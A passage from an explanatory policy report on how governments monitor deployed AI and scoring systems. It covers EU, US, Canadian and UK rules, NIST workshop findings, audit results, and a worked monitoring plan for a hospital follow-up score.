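- **Method.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update.
- **Impact.** It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control the risks.

The manufacturer then doesn't need to submit another application for updates that follow the plan. Similarly, under the EU Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

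A public agency could adopt the same approach even where no regulator requires it. It might commit to retraining every January, testing each new version on records left out of training, and keeping the old version if the new one did worse for any major group. Staff would then have less freedom to change the standard after seeing the results.

However, the plan depends on suitable test data. In the follow-up example, the retrained estimate of 24% would pass a test on the latest admissions and the old estimate of 40% would fail, so the procedure would approve the version that takes patients off the call list. To prevent this, the plan would have to specify a source of outcomes that the old score had not influenced, such as a holdout set.

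### Public records in Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements. The department publishes the result of the assessment.

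Departments must then monitor outcomes on a schedule to check for unintended results and legal compliance. They must also publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives. But departments choose the schedule, and they can state in general terms that a system meets its objectives without separating its effects from those of other changes.

The United Kingdom relies on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for describing algorithmic tools. Government departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to comply since February 2024, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a second answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The government publishes the records in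 one place, and the phased mandatory rollout is continuing.

The collection is not a complete register. When an MP asked how many AI tools central government was using, the minister, Ian Murray, replied on 24 February 2026 that there was no single required mechanism for counting them all (Parallel Parliament). When a tool has no record, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it falls outside the standard, its department has not yet published a record, or its department has overlooked it.

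Even a complete register might describe each model's purpose, data and review schedule without giving the results of any review. To look for a feedback loop, a reader would also need dated records for successive versions, with the training period of each and some account of how officials used the previous one.

### What practitioners told the US standards institute

The rules assume that agencies know how to monitor. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examined that assumption for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the comments and excerpts into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply these to the follow-up service:

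| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do patients with a 40% score still have a 40% risk without a call? |
| Operational | Is the service reliable? | Did every clinic receive its scores this month? |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | What share of flagged patients do nurses call? |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Could an outsider alter the scores? |
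| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | Has the service kept the required logs? |
| Large-scale impacts | What are the wider effects on people? | Do the calls reduce emergency admissions across the region? |

A feedback loop spans more than one row. To recognise it, the service has to compare the model's accuracy with the nurses' responses and the admissions that follow. If three offices each monitored one of these, they could all do their jobs properly and still miss the loop.

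The need for more guidance came up repeatedly in the workshops and papers. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and participants were often unsure what to measure. They wanted performance baselines and agreed limits that would trigger a review. One participant said it was unclear what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly.

Rao and colleagues also list "human-AI feedback loops" as a neglected subject, but they mostly mean how users and systems influence each other and how developers use customers' comments. Another participant came closer to the problem of contaminated training data by asking, if monitoring leads more quickly to intervention, "how does that affect our monitoring of drift?" NIST's paper records the question but does not answer it.

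These findings describe experts' concerns and don't measure how many agencies have each problem. The participants were not a random sample, and the paper mainly covers generative AI. Some of the difficulties it describes, such as judging whether a free-text answer is correct, hardly arise with a score that predicts a hospital admission. Statisticians have had suitable charts for such scores since the 1950s, but agencies that use the scores lack agreed rules on which outcomes to chart and what to do when acting on a score has changed those outcomes.

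### What surveys and audits have found

Most figures on government AI are counts of strategies, inventories or tools. *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, a 2024 report by the UK's National Audit Office, found that 37% of the public bodies that responded to its survey had deployed AI, but only 21% had a strategy for it. So more than two-fifths of the bodies using AI had no strategy. Of all respondents, 70% said a lack of skills was a barrier.

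The position has probably improved since then. The trade publication Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that 63% of departments have a formal strategy, up from 35% in 2025. These figures cover only departments, so they can't be read as a trend with the 2024 survey, which covered a wider range of bodies. The publication adds that the National Audit Office was still warning about a shortage of AI skills in July 2026. Neither set of figures shows how many bodies check their systems after deployment, since a department can publish a strategy without ever comparing predictions with outcomes.

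Audits have found agencies failing at more basic duties. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of 20 federal agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries in their AI inventories. That report predates the current memorandum, so the inventories may be better now. The Netherlands' national audit office examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed to meet its basic requirements.

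The closest evidence on monitoring itself comes from the US tax agency, which documented its audit-sampling models but paused work on validating them. One agency doesn't represent the whole government, but documentation is also the easiest thing for a central office to check. OMB can see whether an inventory exists, but checking whether a hospital score still works requires the scores, the later outcomes and a record of who received help.

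Some agencies have failed to meet simple requirements for records and testing, so it would be unwise to assume that they meet the harder requirement to monitor outcomes. How often they fail to monitor outcomes is unknown.

### A monitoring plan

The rules and the NIST workshops suggest six decisions that an agency should make before it starts using a system. The last column applies them to the follow-up service, using illustrative numbers that assume 100 flagged patients a month.

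| Decision | What the rules require | What the service might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | US: a named official accepts the risk | The head of nursing, with a reviewer from another department |
| Measures | EU: performance throughout the system's life. Canada: outcomes | Calls made, and admissions among patients with and without a call |
| Thresholds | No figure in the general rules of the EU, US, Canada or UK | Investigate if nurses reach fewer than 70% of flagged patients, or if the admission rate without a call moves 10 points from its baseline |
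| Frequency | US: periodic. Canada: scheduled | Monthly for calls, yearly for admissions |
| Power to suspend | EU and US: stop using the system in certain cases | The owner can restore the last approved version the same day |
| Publication | US: an annual inventory. Canada: effectiveness. UK: a transparency record | A yearly table of results, including alarms and the response to each |

The European entries are the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, most of which start in December 2027 or later.

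The threshold for admissions depends on the number of patients. If nurses fail to reach 20 of the 100 flagged patients each month, 240 patients a year go without a call. If about 40% of them are admitted, chance alone gives the yearly admission rate a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A threshold of 10 points will therefore cause few false alarms, but the service will usually miss a real change of five points. Patients whom nurses cannot reach may also be unusually ill, so the service should compare their admission rate with the same group's rate in earlier years, not with the score.

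The two frequencies differ because data on calls is available sooner than data on admissions. The service knows by the end of January how many of that month's flagged patients it called, but must wait another year to know how many had an emergency admission. With monthly figures on calls, it can at least spot a staff shortage while there is still time to act.

Suspension also needs a fallback. If the service switched off the score and had no other way to choose whom to call, emergency admissions among these patients would rise from 24 in 100 back to 40. An owner who fears this rise may hesitate to suspend even a faulty model. Suspension is easier if the owner can restore an earlier version or call patients according to a simple clinical rule.

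Each threshold should also have a planned response. A fall in the share of patients called is a reason to check staffing, and a change in admissions among patients who were not called is a reason to examine the model, the records and the health of the population. Neither change should trigger retraining automatically.

### Cost, privacy and paperwork

Participants in the NIST workshops said comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to review a system's outputs. They also struggled to hire and train qualified staff. Rao and colleagues say some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost.

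For scoring models, the basic measurements can take little work. The benefits office in the earlier example already checked 100 flagged claims a month, so keeping a running total of errors required only a little arithmetic. Checking claims that the model did not flag takes more work for each error found, because most of them are correct. Suppose the office checked 50 of these at random each month and found errors in 5%. After a year, it would have checked 600 claims and found 30 errors, giving a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of about 3.3% to 6.7%. This is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small one.

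OMB accepts that risk management should be proportionate to the expected risk, so a minor tool does not need the same checks as a system that affects medical care. But this does not help a small agency that has a high-risk system and no analyst. If the agency cannot afford even random checks and someone to interpret them, that is a reason not to deploy the system.

Monitoring can also intrude on people's privacy, because it may involve keeping detailed logs for years. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and activities can identify a person even when the log contains no name. Removing detail protects people but makes the logs less useful. The law may also prevent organisations from sharing logs that contain personal data.

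An agency can reduce this risk by separating the people who link the records from those who read the results. A small team might match scores, actions and outcomes, then give the system's owner only monthly totals for each range of scores. The team could delete the link to individuals once the outcomes were complete. Even totals might identify someone in a very small group, so the team would have to combine several months or withhold the figures.

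Checking whether a model makes more errors for some groups than others is harder, because it may require data, such as ethnicity, that the agency does not otherwise need. The EU AI Act allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. Not collecting the data protects people from its misuse, but may leave the agency unable to tell whether its model treats them unfairly.

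The complaint about paperwork comes partly from people who want to do more monitoring. One workshop participant said that an organisation could take months to approve a field study, even when the study was exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research. The system might have changed by then.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says that risk assessments, inventories and ways to challenge a decision do a great deal to build trust in government AI. This is a reason to keep some documentation, but trust is not evidence that a system works. An agency could fill in every form and still have no record of which patients it called. When time is short, agencies should prioritize that record over a longer description of the software, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the record later.
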